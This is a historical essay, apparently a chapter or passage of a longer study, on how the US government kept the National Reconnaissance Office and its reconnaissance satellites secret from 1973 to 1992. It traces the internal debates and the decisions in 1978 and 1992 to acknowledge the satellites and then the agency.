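The National Reconnaissance Office's *Analysis of "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky"*, a Top Secret document prepared for use in Congress, split Stern's article into 24 numbered allegations, checked each one, and flatly rejected three. Two came from an unnamed official, who had told Stern that every such satellite program had enormous overruns and that secrecy made overruns easier. The agency's staff replied that costs typically grew by about 8 percent, including inflation. The third was that senior congressional overseers did not know about the NRO. The staff answered that the chairmen of the armed services and appropriations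 committees could learn whatever they liked, and that other members received briefings if their chairman wished.

Stern was largely right about the organization itself. He thought the agency's name was classified Top Secret, when it was only Secret, and that it had appeared in print just once before. He described the people who knew about its activities as a relative handful of specialists. The staff countered that 86,000 people had access to at least one of the compartments. That figure includes people who saw only some of the intelligence, so it is not a count of those who knew the NRO's name, but that is still a lot of people to have kept quiet. The staff also found it curious that Stern's account of the agency's products covered intercepted signals but left out photography, its main business.

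### Two accounts of the disclosure

In August 1977 the NRO staff wrote a chronology of the leaks for their new director, Hans Mark. Stern and Richelson both trace the disclosure to the October report, but the staff's chronology, in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Protection of NRO Identity* (1977), omits that report and links the *Post* article only to the debate over Plummer.

They dated a second disclosure to December 13, four days after the article. The DCI had sent Congress a summary of foreign intelligence spending, with separate lines for the CIA, the National Security Agency and the NRO. A congressional staff member knew that the figures were classified but not that the NRO's name was, and noted in the *Congressional Record* that the DCI had reported all three budgets.

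The October report certainly appeared, because the agency kept a copy of the page and its director complained about it within three weeks. The evidence for the December entry is weaker, since it comes from a chronology written more than three years later. The staff may have misremembered the October incident, especially as NRO officials in 1973 had also described that one as an item in the *Congressional Record*. But there were probably two separate accidents, because the stories differ over who made the mistake and what was printed, and only the later one includes the staff's memory of what followed. *Congressional Quarterly*, a Washington publication about Congress, made numerous inquiries about the NRO, and everyone it contacted reportedly answered "don't know".

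### "Yes, there is an NRO"

The NRO staff expected many questions after the *Post* article. The next day they recommended that the Pentagon respond that, as a matter of policy, the Department of Defense did not discuss reconnaissance activities. The NRO's director raised this with James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, who consulted William Colby, the director of central intelligence. Schlesinger and Colby chose a franker answer. If asked, the Pentagon's press office would say, "Yes, there is an NRO", add that a senior Air Force civilian ran it, and say that everything else was classified.

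According to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) chronology, the article brought no inquiries. The agreed answer went unused for eleven weeks. On February 27, 1974, after a routine news conference, Mike Shanahan of the Associated Press privately asked the Pentagon's spokesman, Jerry Friedheim, what he could say about the NRO. Friedheim gave the agreed answer and added that certain intelligence matters were administered through the office. The Associated Press ran no story.

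In April 1975 the CBS program *60 Minutes* asked in writing whether the NRO existed, whether it was part of the Air Force, how many people it had, what its budget was and whether any of its staff would talk, even in confidence. The Pentagon confirmed that the office existed and said all details were classified. It no longer mentioned a senior Air Force civilian, as it had before. When the program aired in July, CBS told its viewers only that the NRO was in the Pentagon.

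Shanahan had official confirmation, but only of a fact the *Post* had already printed. *Congressional Quarterly* found nobody who would answer its questions, and the NRO staff believed it produced no story because no information was available. A reporter who wanted to go further needed a budget document, a contract or an official willing to talk, and the compartments had been built to withhold these. Stern got as far as he did because a quarrel over a nomination had given people in Congress and the Pentagon a reason to talk to him. After the quarrel ended and Plummer took the job and became the NRO's director, the subject was no longer connected to the news.

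The committee chairmen who could have held hearings on the NRO already knew about it before the leak and had agreed to keep it secret. Proxmire, however, wanted to press the issue, but he had to refer to "certain intelligence matters" in his press release and ask the chairman of the Armed Services Committee to look into them.

Taken by itself, Friedheim's answer was an official acknowledgment, but Richelson points out that nobody considered such replies to be declassification. The name therefore remained Secret, and insiders still could not use it outside the compartments. Early in February 1974, three weeks before Shanahan asked his question, officials had shelved a press release that would have announced the NRO's existence. A published announcement would have been much harder to take back than a private reply to one reporter, which people could forget and the Pentagon could later stop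 giving.

The Pentagon was just as cautious with written requests. In 1975 and 1976, several people asked for details about the NRO under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The Pentagon replied that as a matter of policy it did not discuss reconnaissance activities, using the sentence the NRO staff had proposed in 1973. This reply did not confirm that the agency existed, even though a television producer could learn that it did.

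The name also came up in court. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had written a book about the agency with John Marks, and the CIA was trying to have several hundred items removed as classified, including references to the NRO. During negotiations, the CIA dropped its objections to many items, including those references, so the court never had to decide whether the government could lawfully classify a name that newspapers had printed. The CIA had let the book use the name without confirming that it was accurate.

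### The case for a simple rule

The 1977 staff memo argued for keeping the name secret, although its own chronology showed how often the name had come out. The argument was mainly about the habits of people inside the government. If officials could write "NRO" in papers outside the compartments, they would soon attach the initials to the names of people and offices. Readers who did not recognize the initials would ask about them, and colleagues would explain aloud or with a note in the margin. Each explanation would reveal a little more about how the program was managed and make the agency easier for Soviet intelligence to target. Under the existing rule, nobody discussed the NRO outside secure channels, and nobody had to judge how much detail was safe. The memo recommended no change until the government was ready to release specific facts, such as the agency's location, organization and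 people.

Events in 1973 and 1974 support this argument's point about confusion. In November 1973, shortly before the *Post* article, Nixon approved acknowledging the photographic satellites, but not the satellites that intercepted signals, inside the government at the Secret level. McLucas (1973), in *Modification of the Security Controls for the Products of Photographic Reconnaissance Satellites*, warned Schlesinger that confused people might reveal the signals satellites by accident. The following summer, the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, printed a Secret article that discussed the NRO and its signals satellites. The staff of the President's intelligence advisory board asked the NRO whether these subjects were now classified only as Secret. According to the National Reconnaissance Office file on the breach, NRO staff called the article a "revolutionary departure" from policy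 and learned that the CIA's security center apparently intended to do nothing.

There is less evidence that each admission to the press would lead to another. By August 1977 the Pentagon had been ready to confirm the NRO's existence for more than three and a half years, and the only slip in the chronology is Friedheim's extra sentence. The next reply was shorter than his. The staff could have answered that the press got no further because people inside the government were still obeying the strict rule. If so, the strict rule had to apply only to insiders, and the Pentagon could confirm the agency's existence to reporters without losing control of the details.

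On July 11, 1974, the board of intelligence chiefs discussed whether to admit publicly to photographic satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on Release of "Fact Of"* (1974), a staff officer's record of the discussion, records Colby's argument that in an open society it made no sense to keep secret something that everyone knew, and that it was no longer proper to go on "holding the fig leaf". The representative of the Atomic Energy Commission feared that the press would call it a foolish secret. General Lew Allen, the head of the National Security Agency, replied that the policy appeared silly but clearly worked. He said it kept contractors and purchasing officers from talking about what they were buying, the government had never had to deny that the satellites existed, and a new policy might not work as well.

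They were talking about the satellites, but the same considerations applied to the office's name. Allen was right that a rule can look absurd and still keep people quiet. Colby was concerned with what the public would think of officials who enforced it, and Allen had no answer. The rule could also damage secrecy, because people who see a classification stamp on something they have read in the newspaper may take other stamps less seriously. The government eventually accepted this argument for rocket launches. Richelson writes that the NRO began to acknowledge its launches in 1996 because outsiders could easily identify them, and because hiding them was costly and weakened the classification system.

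Supporters of the policy replied that foreign governments paid attention to who was speaking. In March 1974, a security officer commenting on a draft security study wrote in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Review of Proposed Draft* (1974) that other countries could distinguish "official" from "speculative" material for themselves. This was the diplomatic argument of 1960, that Moscow would have to respond to an official statement, now applied to the existence of an office. The argument was much weaker in this case, since Moscow could not respond by shooting the office down, and naming it did not admit to any particular flight over Soviet territory.

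### Wagner's paper and the return to silence

In 1979 Stansfield Turner, the DCI, believed that the names of the NRO and its program no longer met the test for classification. He discussed declassifying the agency's existence with the secretary of defense that October, and various offices were ordered to study the question. By November an official complained that someone at the NRO who was supposed to be helping was "just stalling and doing nothing".

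On April 15, 1980, Abraham Wagner sent the NRO what he called a "devil's advocate" paper on declassifying its existence. Wagner ran Analytical Assessments Corporation, a small research firm in Marina del Rey, California, which had just completed a study for the Pentagon of what open sources revealed about American surveillance systems. He examined the assumptions behind the debate, set out four options, and mentioned that the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the NRO existed but would provide nothing else.

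The paper reached two senior NRO officials, Jimmie Hill and deputy director Donald Haas, in July. The person who forwarded it found none of the arguments for declassification persuasive, and expected Hill and Haas to value the paper mainly for helping to block declassification. Haas apparently circled Wagner's remark about the press office. After that, the Pentagon stopped confirming that the NRO existed.

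Richelson suggests that the paper may have led to greater secrecy. He is right to be cautious, because the evidence is a circle on a page and a later change of policy. Haas may well not have known what the press office was telling reporters, or may have forgotten, since hardly anyone seems to have asked. Either way, the Pentagon could withdraw the 1973 reply without retracting anything publicly. The name was still as easy to find in a library, but a reporter who called to check it could no longer get an official to confirm it.

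In 1991 Turner, long out of office, wrote about the agency in *Foreign Affairs*. He had to call it the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency", and explained that its real name was classified "for reasons that are difficult to comprehend". Welles had printed that name in the *New York Times* twenty years earlier, and the government acknowledged it in 1992.

The *Times* had returned to the subject on March 1, 1981, reporting that the new Reagan administration was considering whether to declassify the NRO's existence. Wagner wrote to the government the same day to suggest that it start planning for that possibility. But Major Richard McCormick, who worked for the Pentagon's head of policy review, thought the newspaper was "baiting" the government into responding with information that reporters could use to investigate further.

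## Why did the government admit to spy satellites in 1978?

When the *Times* reported on that question in 1981, the government had already acknowledged the satellites themselves. In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on October 1, 1978, President Jimmy Carter said that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites. Officials had argued about making such a statement since at least December 1963, the date of the earliest memo in Richelson's published collection on the subject. They didn't have to settle the argument until the United States began negotiating limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union.

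Each side would need a way to count the other's missiles, and satellites could do that without inspectors on the ground. In September 1968 the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed letting American negotiators speak of "information-gathering satellites". They also argued for disclosure, starting with a lower classification. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Talking Notes for NSAM 156 Committee Working Group Meeting* records a discussion of this a week later. One of the main points was that a treaty would not mention observation satellites explicitly. Negotiators came to call the satellites "national technical means of verification".

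### Kissinger's refusal in 1972

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or defeat them by deliberate concealment. Nixon then had to convince Congress that the United States would catch any cheating, but his officials were forbidden to say how.

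On June 8, Laird, by now secretary of defense, advised Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to acknowledge the satellites publicly. He wrote that they were already widely known, and that admitting they existed would make the government's assurances about verification credible. He wanted only a few spokesmen to discuss them, within limits. The CIA, ACDA and the State Department also favored disclosure, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972), a day-by-day reconstruction by the agency's staff. Edward David, the President's science adviser, strongly opposed it.

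Several of Laird's own officials disagreed with him. In *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, a draft prepared for him that spring, Tucker, McLucas and colleagues agreed that the satellites were common knowledge but argued against admitting to them. If everyone concerned with ratification already knew or assumed that the satellites existed, admitting it could not win votes. Official confirmation would be new, however, and that revived the 1960 fear that Moscow would have to respond, this time under pressure from its own military and security services. Other countries might also try to outlaw satellite reconnaissance. The treaty had made this more dangerous, because it allowed each side to verify compliance only by means consistent with international law.

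Their other objection was that one disclosure would lead to the next. Tucker and colleagues saw no enforceable way to separate the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance from "facts about" it. They reported no strong opposition to admitting only that the satellites existed, if disclosure could stop there, but some officials believed that "the wound will not heal". These officials expected Congress and the press to demand details, and the public to learn the extent, success and limits of the program within months. The Soviets could then work out what the satellites missed and cheat there.

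The draft never led to a decision. Gardiner Tucker, the assistant secretary who was supposed to present it to Laird, ended up taking no side. The NRO had submitted a position in favor of disclosure, but it changed its mind too. After Helms voiced "second thoughts", NRO staff urged McLucas to send a restated position, according to correspondence released by the NRO.

Kissinger left for Japan without deciding. Two of his aides, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Philip Odeen, recommended against disclosure, and he agreed with them. On June 17 his deputy, Alexander Haig, informed the agencies. The NRO's staff welcomed the decision but had not expected it. They guessed that Kissinger thought disclosure would not help ratification and might provoke a reaction from the Soviets or a third country. This fits their earlier impression, recorded in another NRO memo, that he and Nixon would do almost anything to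 get SALT through Congress without a long debate.

The administration had meanwhile nearly made the admission by accident. In his public letter sending the treaty to Congress, Nixon wrote that it would prohibit interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification", as quoted in a National Reconnaissance Office memo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had persuaded officials to remove a similar passage from the draft, but the National Security Council staff had restored it. When the Joint Chiefs asked how the sentence fitted with Kissinger's refusal, the council's staff told them to read it as hypothetical.

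### Seven levels of disclosure

After the press leaks of 1973, the intelligence chiefs asked whether the whole program still needed covert security. A committee under Robert Singel, the NRO's deputy director, drew on the agency's staff and program managers, the CIA's security office and Colby's staff. A senior group then made the committee rewrite its report to give the arguments on both sides of each question. The rewritten report, in the NRO's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974), is the fullest surviving account of what insiders thought would happen with each step toward openness.

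The committee defined seven levels. The first six range from complete silence to naming the contractors. Under the seventh, the government would have released nothing to the public but abolished its internal special access lists.

| Level | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy in force before the leaks | Silence discourages questions, and everyone understands the rule | Protecting what everybody knows makes real secrets seem less important |
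| Declassify the names of the NRO and its program, but not the mission | Ends the ridicule over a name already in print | Tacitly admits reconnaissance from above and alerts all of Congress |
| Declassify the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance | Makes the government more credible about its remaining secrets | Could bring UN censure or cost the United States foreign bases, and would be irreversible |
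| Identify the director and deputy director | Gives outsiders one point of contact and solves both men's cover problem | Gives reporters a second line of inquiry, into the CIA's role |
| Release the organization, budgets and personnel | Shows Congress and the public how the money is spent | Shows foreign intelligence services the same thing |
| Identify program offices and contractors, but not program details | Might attract new companies | Eastman Kodak's name alone would suggest photography |
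| End the compartments but keep everything classified | Simplifies the system | Makes compromise more likely and contractors harder to manage |

The committee recognized that the original danger had faded, because the Soviets had their own satellites and had at least tacitly agreed to leave American ones alone. Objections were now more likely to come from countries without satellites. Brazil had proposed a treaty at the United Nations to regulate observation from space, and the committee most feared a ban on observing any country without that country's consent.

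The committee was inconsistent about whether official statements mattered more than press reports. It doubted that people often noticed the difference, but it defended the old policy with the familiar argument that no country had to protest until someone officially confronted it with the satellites.

Many of the objections to naming the agency were about bureaucracy. The committee expected ordinary budget procedures to follow, and then an ordinary organization, with more auditors, more salesmen and members of Congress seeking contracts for companies in their home states. The NRO worked quickly because its program offices had great authority and needed approval from few people. Its managers wanted to keep that freedom, and secrecy protected it. The committee also predicted that people would soon want to know more than the name. The only organizations it could think of whose name and leadership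 were public, but nothing else, were "nefarious groups such as the Mafia."

The members disagreed about how much secrecy to keep. Most wanted to relax the existing system only where a particular problem required it. The CIA's representatives, except those from its satellite program office, wanted to declassify the satellites' existence, the NRO's existence and purpose, and the size of the program, and to keep everything else in compartments. The committee compromised. It formally recommended that the government declassify the NRO's name and initials, and that Colby recommend declassifying the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance as well, with the White House judging the political risk. The members thought the programs had little to gain from this second step, but the satellites were plainly no longer a secret.

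Plummer, the NRO's director, accepted only half of this. In a covering memo dated June 19, 1974, he told Colby that it was entirely appropriate to acknowledge the agency, because the press had named it many times and the Pentagon had confirmed its existence that year. He opposed acknowledging the satellites because he expected official complaints from other countries and a series of questions that security rules would prevent anyone from answering properly.

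### The board meeting of July 1974

On July 11, Colby asked the US Intelligence Board, made up of the intelligence chiefs, whether to admit to the satellites. In the *NRO Staff Opinion on the USIB Declassification Motion* (1974), written beforehand, the NRO's staff conceded that silence "seems ludicrous on its surface", but argued that China and the developing countries now posed the threat Russia had posed in the early 1960s. In notes on the policy of silence, the NRO also credited it with thirteen years free of diplomatic protests, which is true only if the loud Soviet complaints about "space espionage" are not counted.

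General Allen of the National Security Agency (NSA) made the most effective case against Colby. The United States Intelligence Board's *Modification of Security Classification* (1974), the official minutes, records his argument. Allen asked whether the government still meant to restrain public discussion, because the rule against mentioning satellites was the only effective restraint he knew. He said officials in Washington might understand that a change was narrow, but people farther from the center would interpret it more loosely and start to discuss other things. He called disclosures wedges, which "go only one way". He was especially worried about the satellites that intercepted signals, because a country that knew about them could deny them information.

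Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), sent a memo opposing disclosure, which his colleague Amrom Katz read aloud. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, Iklé's basic point was that there was nothing to gain and much to lose. Katz added that no international law covered reconnaissance from space, and that the Russians might call it espionage instead of observation if they learned exactly how good the pictures were. ACDA had supported disclosure in 1972, when it had a treaty to defend.

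The State Department had also just changed sides. Its representative spoke against the proposal but privately told an NRO staff officer that this was not his own view. The officer later learned that the department had originally favored the proposal and that Under Secretary Joseph Sisco had reversed its position, according to an NRO memo. The FBI's representative supported Allen and thought that people given a little more freedom to talk would take a lot more.

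Vice Admiral Vincent de Poix, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave the best reasons for disclosure. The government could publish selected photographs to prove a Soviet treaty violation or show a new weapon. He also thought that admitting to photographic satellites might act as a "lightning rod", drawing reporters away from more sensitive work. Kissinger could just mention the satellites in a speech. The Atomic Energy Commission's representative and Colby's own deputy, General Vernon Walters, were also in favor. The three military services agreed without much conviction, and the Navy's representative put his service's support at 51 to 49.

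Colby therefore had a weak majority. He sent the arguments to Kissinger on August 21 and explained that officials who faced questions about arms control had to either break the rules or appear unresponsive. Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, wrote the next day that disclosure had little benefit and carried great risk. A National Security Council working group sided with Schlesinger on November 1, and Wilson (1974), in *DCI Proposal to Declassify "the fact of" Satellite Photographic Reconnaissance*, recommended keeping the Secret classification. Richelson dates that memo to January 11, which must be wrong because the group was answering letters written in August. In 1974 Colby had a more sensible policy but could show no pressing need for it, while his opponents could point to specific dangers.

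Further studies produced no decision. In June 1976 the deputy secretary of defense told George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, that two recent reviews had reached different conclusions. One recommended acknowledging the signals satellites as well. Allen objected that circulating a paper on the question would reveal those satellites to readers without the proper clearance. By August 1977 Hans Mark, the NRO's new director, expected the pressure for some kind of declassification to be "too strong to resist".

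### Carter and SALT II

The pressure to admit to the satellites came from opponents of SALT II, the second arms treaty, which Carter's administration was negotiating. They charged that the Soviets had cheated on the first agreement and that the United States could not properly verify another. *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives* (Blake, 1978) gave the CIA's comments on an interagency paper about how to answer these critics. According to that paper, members of Congress had been briefed and people who followed foreign affairs knew what "national technical means" meant, but much of the public did not and might think the government was being evasive because it had a weak case. Tucker and colleagues had assumed in 1972 that everyone who mattered already knew about the satellites, but by 1978 the administration was trying to reach people who did not.

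Senior officials had also kept mentioning the satellites in public. President Johnson said in Tennessee in the 1960s that they had photographed Soviet missiles and justified the cost of the entire space program. In 1972, Secretary of State William Rogers named them as a means of monitoring SALT, though Kissinger refused to do so that year. Carter talked about them on a radio call-in program in March 1977. None of these remarks changed the classification, although Carter lowered it from Secret to Confidential in May 1978.

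On August 7 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged Carter to go further. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, held back their memo until a committee on space policy could review the matter. The agencies disagreed mainly about the consequences. Some believed pressure for more disclosure would be practically irresistible. Others believed the government could limit what it disclosed, as it did with nuclear weapons, whose existence it admitted while keeping their deployment secret.

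John Blake, the CIA's deputy director for administration, doubted that the plan would achieve its purpose. He called admitting to satellites without publishing pictures an "empty shell" that would convince no doubters, and he thought publishing pictures would help the Soviets hide things. He worried that former staff who had held clearances would decide for themselves what the new rule allowed. He also objected to asking the President for a decision before planning how to carry it out. By contrast, in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NRO Comments on the Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives* (1978), Mark had no fundamental objection to a carefully prepared admission about photographic satellites, provided that the signals satellites stayed classified.

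The State Department first wanted to release photographs with the announcement, but then decided that this needed more study. On September 20, the committee agreed to recommend admitting only that the satellites existed. Carter approved this the next day and planned to make the announcement on October 1. Turner feared that an announcement would weaken the prosecution of William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who was about to stand trial for selling the Soviets the manual of the KH-11, the newest photographic satellite. The Justice Department disagreed. Turner also advised Carter not to point out that he was changing policy, because this might provoke the public and foreign intelligence services.

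Officials had ten days to prepare. They arranged to notify the Soviet Union, the NATO allies and Congress, and wrote authorized answers to 31 likely questions, which only one Pentagon office could give. The CIA's *Public Acknowledgment of the "Fact of" Photoreconnaissance Satellites* (1978) includes a plan for keeping everything else secret. The plan acknowledges, as opponents had argued, that nobody could discuss the "fact of" the satellites without implying some "facts about" them, so officials needed to define clearly which facts the announcement gave away.

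### The reaction

The State Department surveyed reactions two weeks after the speech, and its findings are in the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978). Congressional offices treated the news as a "non-event", though they were glad the administration had finally acknowledged the satellites. A Soviet diplomat named Vasev, whom the department had told in advance, described photographic satellites as the backbone of both sides' verification. He warned that other countries might be more sensitive, and noted that Moscow had never acknowledged its own satellites. Australia wanted more information so that its ministers could answer questions. No government had complained at the United Nations, although the department still expected the subject to come up there.

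Two weeks was too short to rule out a slow campaign by the developing countries, but the CIA had still seen no adverse reaction by mid-November. Fear of the Soviet response had helped justify secrecy since 1960, but the Soviets responded with a polite conversation. Robert Rosenberg of the National Security Council staff thought the outcome was very good compared with what opponents of disclosure had forecast.

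The announcement helped SALT II less. Speakers who promoted the treaty found it easier to explain verification, but audiences remained skeptical and wanted to hear about the hardware. The State Department thought it might eventually have to say more, and the CIA noted that it had predicted this. A June 1980 article in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings described the speech as preparation for a Senate battle in which the government might have had to release photographs.

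The admission could not settle every doubt about verifying SALT II, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reports that Senator John Glenn, who basically supported arms control, told Carter he was worried about the loss of bases in Iran from which the CIA had monitored Soviet missile tests. Photographs could show how many missile silos the Soviets had built, but they could not replace the radio data that a missile sent back in flight. By 1976 the United States had satellites that could intercept such data, but these were the ones Allen and Mark wanted to protect, and nobody could mention them in public to reassure Glenn.

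### The satellites without the agency

Carter acknowledged the satellites but not the NRO, the reverse of what Plummer had wanted. On September 28, 1978, three days before the speech, NRO staff learned from the agency's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) that the NRO was "still not officially admissible". They also could not admit that SAFSS, their cover office in the Pentagon, had anything to do with satellites.

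Plummer and Carter were trying to solve different problems. Plummer was dealing with a leak, and he could confirm the agency's name without telling Brazil or China that an American camera had passed overhead. Carter wanted voters to believe that the United States could count Soviet missiles, and naming a Pentagon office would not help persuade them.

Acknowledging the satellites before the agency, as Carter did, was also the more logical sequence for anyone who wanted to protect the satellites. Singel's committee had feared that naming the agency would reveal its mission, and many of its members thought the government should acknowledge the satellites before considering further disclosures. The October 1978 acknowledgment removed that objection to naming the NRO, but the arguments about management, contractors and the CIA's role kept the name classified for another fourteen years.

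### How slippery was the slope?

The officials who warned of a slippery slope in 1972 predicted that the program's extent and limits would be widely known within months. Official disclosure was much slower. The next admission Richelson lists about the satellites' abilities came in June 1987, when a revised directive from President Reagan declassified the fact that they could deliver pictures almost as soon as they took them. Allen had told the board in 1974 that it could not treat photographic and signals satellites separately, but the government did not acknowledge collecting signals from space until 1996, eighteen years after Carter's speech.

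Allen was right about the direction. Each later change to the "fact of" policy allowed officials to say more, and no president took back what Carter had said. This does not prove that one admission caused the next. The Cold War ended between the second and the third, and each change needed someone to propose it and the White House to approve it. Objections also still mattered. When the NRO proposed acknowledging the signals satellites in 1995, State Department analysts worried about Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted the satellites' ground stations.

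It is harder to judge whether people with clearances talked more freely after 1978, as Allen and Blake feared, because official directives do not record gossip among contractors. But the worst known loss of that year, Kampiles's sale of the KH-11 manual, happened before Carter spoke, while the strict rule was still in force. The government's preparations may also have helped. In 1974 Singel had called for extreme caution unless the government had some way to keep one disclosure from leading to others. In 1978 it had prepared answers, chosen a single office to give them, and told everyone with a clearance that their own obligations had not changed.

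## What led the government to acknowledge the NRO in 1992?

Less than a year after Carter acknowledged the satellites, intelligence officials concluded that the name of the agency behind them did not need to be secret either. Turner, the DCI, wanted to replace the compartments that had multiplied since 1960, including BYEMAN and TALENT-KEYHOLE, with a single system called APEX. An official working on the new rules wrote in a memo of September 28, 1979, published by Richelson, that the names of the NRO and its program "fail to meet the test of classification", which is whether disclosure would damage national security. Newspapers had been printing the name for eight years and the Pentagon had been willing to confirm it for nearly six, so it was hard to argue that a formal admission would do harm.

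Turner's plan to declassify the NRO's name lapsed because it was a small part of a larger reform, APEX. The government could have declassified the name separately, but officials had written the change into the APEX rules, so it depended on those rules taking effect. Turner had not put APEX into effect when Reagan replaced Carter in January 1981, and the new administration never did. A separate study of the NRO's status, which Turner had also ordered, had already stalled. The name stayed classified for another eleven years, although the government's own officials had judged that it should not be.

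### Faga's case for openness

Martin Faga, who became the NRO's director in September 1989, revived the idea. Faga was an electrical engineer who had joined the CIA in 1972 and learned only after starting work that the job was in the NRO. He later spent twelve years on the staff of the House intelligence committee, where he got to know one of its members, Dick Cheney. Cheney became secretary of defense in 1989 and chose Faga to run the agency.

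In the NRO's *Mr Martin Faga Interviewed by Gerald Haines* (1996), Faga recalled that he arrived already believing, from what he had seen in Congress, that the government should acknowledge the NRO. He told Cheney that its existence was "classified, but it's not secret", and that this was corrosive because people would not take the agency's real security needs seriously while it insisted on a secret that everybody knew.

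Faga also had an example from his own family. His son Jeff graduated from the Naval Academy in 1991, and shortly afterwards Faga's hometown newspaper ran a long and fairly accurate article about the NRO and Faga's role in it. Security officers worried that people in the fleet would ask Jeff about it, so they briefed him. That evening Jeff told his father the briefing had been fine, except that he "never could figure out what the secret was".

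Faga's other reason was military. Satellites could now deliver information soon enough for commanders to use it in battle, and Faga thought ordinary forces needed to know who the NRO was, what it did and roughly what its systems could do, so that they could train with those systems. Ordinary forces work at the Secret level, without access to compartmented information. The NRO's name was classified only Secret, but it was inside a compartment, so most officers were not cleared to know it.

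Only Faga's complaint about corrosion was a reason to tell the public. The government could have satisfied the military argument by taking the name out of its compartment and keeping it classified Secret, which would have let an Army captain read about the NRO without officially confirming it to the public.

### The war, the bill and the panel

The Gulf War of 1991 is a weaker explanation than it might seem. Faga denied that it had changed his mind, and the complaints afterwards were mostly about distribution. He said most of the satellite pictures had reached the Gulf, but the services had trouble getting them to the troops. The Army had been spending about $100 million a year on equipment for using satellite data, and the Air Force about $3 million in a good year. Acknowledging the NRO would not have supplied the missing equipment. The war did give the NRO more customers, however, and Laurie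 writes that in 1992 the agency set up an Operational Support Office to serve forces in the field. More customers meant that more people had to know about an agency whose existence was officially secret.

Pressure from Congress explains the timing better. In June 1990, after the upheavals in Eastern Europe, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence announced a review of how the intelligence agencies were organized. Its staff interviewed nearly 130 current and former officials, according to the committee's *Committee Activities* (1993). On February 5, 1992, the chairman, David Boren, introduced a reorganization bill, which led to the first law that comprehensively set out what each part of American intelligence was responsible for.

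The committee wanted Congress to stop "hiding behind the ambiguities of existing law", and argued that openly acknowledging secret activities in a public statute could only improve public confidence. This was awkward for the NRO, because its name was classified Secret and Congress could not print it in a public law. But a description of American intelligence would be plainly incomplete without the NRO, which Faga called the biggest single national program in American intelligence.

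Robert Gates, who had become director of central intelligence in November 1991, already favored more openness. Testifying on the Kennedy assassination files in May 1992, he said he had approved new guidelines for the CIA's historical records, with a presumption in favor of declassification. He had also promised the Senate to review how the intelligence agencies were organized, and by April 1992 he had recommendations from fourteen task forces.

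In March 1992 Gates set up a panel under Robert Fuhrman, a former chief operating officer of Lockheed, to study the NRO's future. The panel's terms of reference, published by The Black Vault, included the issues raised by the Senate bill and a similar House bill. In April the panel recommended that the government declassify the NRO's existence. It also made proposals about the agency's structure and office locations.

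The panel was not entirely independent of the NRO. Lockheed had been one of the agency's contractors since Corona. Faga recalled a panel that was almost certainly Fuhrman's, although the interview transcript gives it another name. He said many of its members had worked in or with the NRO and were very open to his suggestions. He was talking about reorganization and did not claim to have suggested acknowledging the NRO, but he had favored doing so for years, and the members probably knew it.

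### How much did the end of the Cold War matter?

The Soviet collapse contributed to the decision more by prompting Congress to reconsider how intelligence worked than by changing the risks of disclosure. According to the foreword to Berkowitz's *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years* (2011), the agency was originally kept secret to protect the satellites as a source of intelligence and to avoid offending the countries they passed over. Moscow had reacted politely to Carter's announcement in 1978, so by 1992 the concern about giving offense was mostly about other countries. Faga thought this concern was legitimate but out of date, because many countries and some companies were by then taking detailed pictures from space.

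The NRO's *National Reconnaissance Office Review and Redaction Guide* (2015) gives the Cold War more weight, claiming that the agency had to remain covert until 1992 because its Cold War mission was sensitive. But officials had found in 1979, during the Cold War, that the agency's name did not qualify for classification.

The Soviet collapse changed the NRO's standing in Washington. Its budget was under pressure, and in September 1992 another task force advised Gates to plan for fewer satellite programs. The task force wrote in its report, published by The Black Vault, that no single development now deserved the attention once given to possible Soviet breakthroughs in strategic weapons. The NRO therefore had good reason to want soldiers and legislators to know what it did for them, though Faga did not give this as a motive.

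Richelson attributes the change to the wider use of satellite intelligence, the Senate committee, the Fuhrman panel and the views of Faga, the NRO's director. The documents best support the roles of Faga and the committee. An NRO director had recommended acknowledgment in 1974 and a DCI had favored it in 1979, both without success, so support from senior insiders was not enough. In 1992 Congress was considering a bill that raised the question, and both Faga and the senators favored acknowledgment. Much of the evidence for Faga's influence comes from Faga himself, but the memo he signed that July confirms that he was arguing for acknowledgment at the time, and he cited both the panel and the committee in support.

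### From April to September

The government took five months to act on the panel's advice. On May 1 the NRO's board of directors gave guidance on making the covert organization overt. The guidance covered the unclassified description of the mission, which officials to name, the agency's location and how to handle requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Within days the agency's lawyers and security officers had a list of problems, including lawsuits and the physical security of buildings.

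The security officers apparently would have preferred to keep the NRO covert, since a May 28 working paper outlines their alternative position. In another paper that day, the staff identified four big issues: preserving the good aspects of the NRO, deciding how much of its structure to reveal, opening compartments to support the military, and dealing with public requests for records. Managers had worried since at least 1974 that openness would turn the NRO into an ordinary bureaucracy.

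In July, the staff also discussed foreign reactions with Richard Curl, an official in the State Department's intelligence bureau. According to Faga, the NRO consulted Britain and Australia directly, and both encouraged the change.

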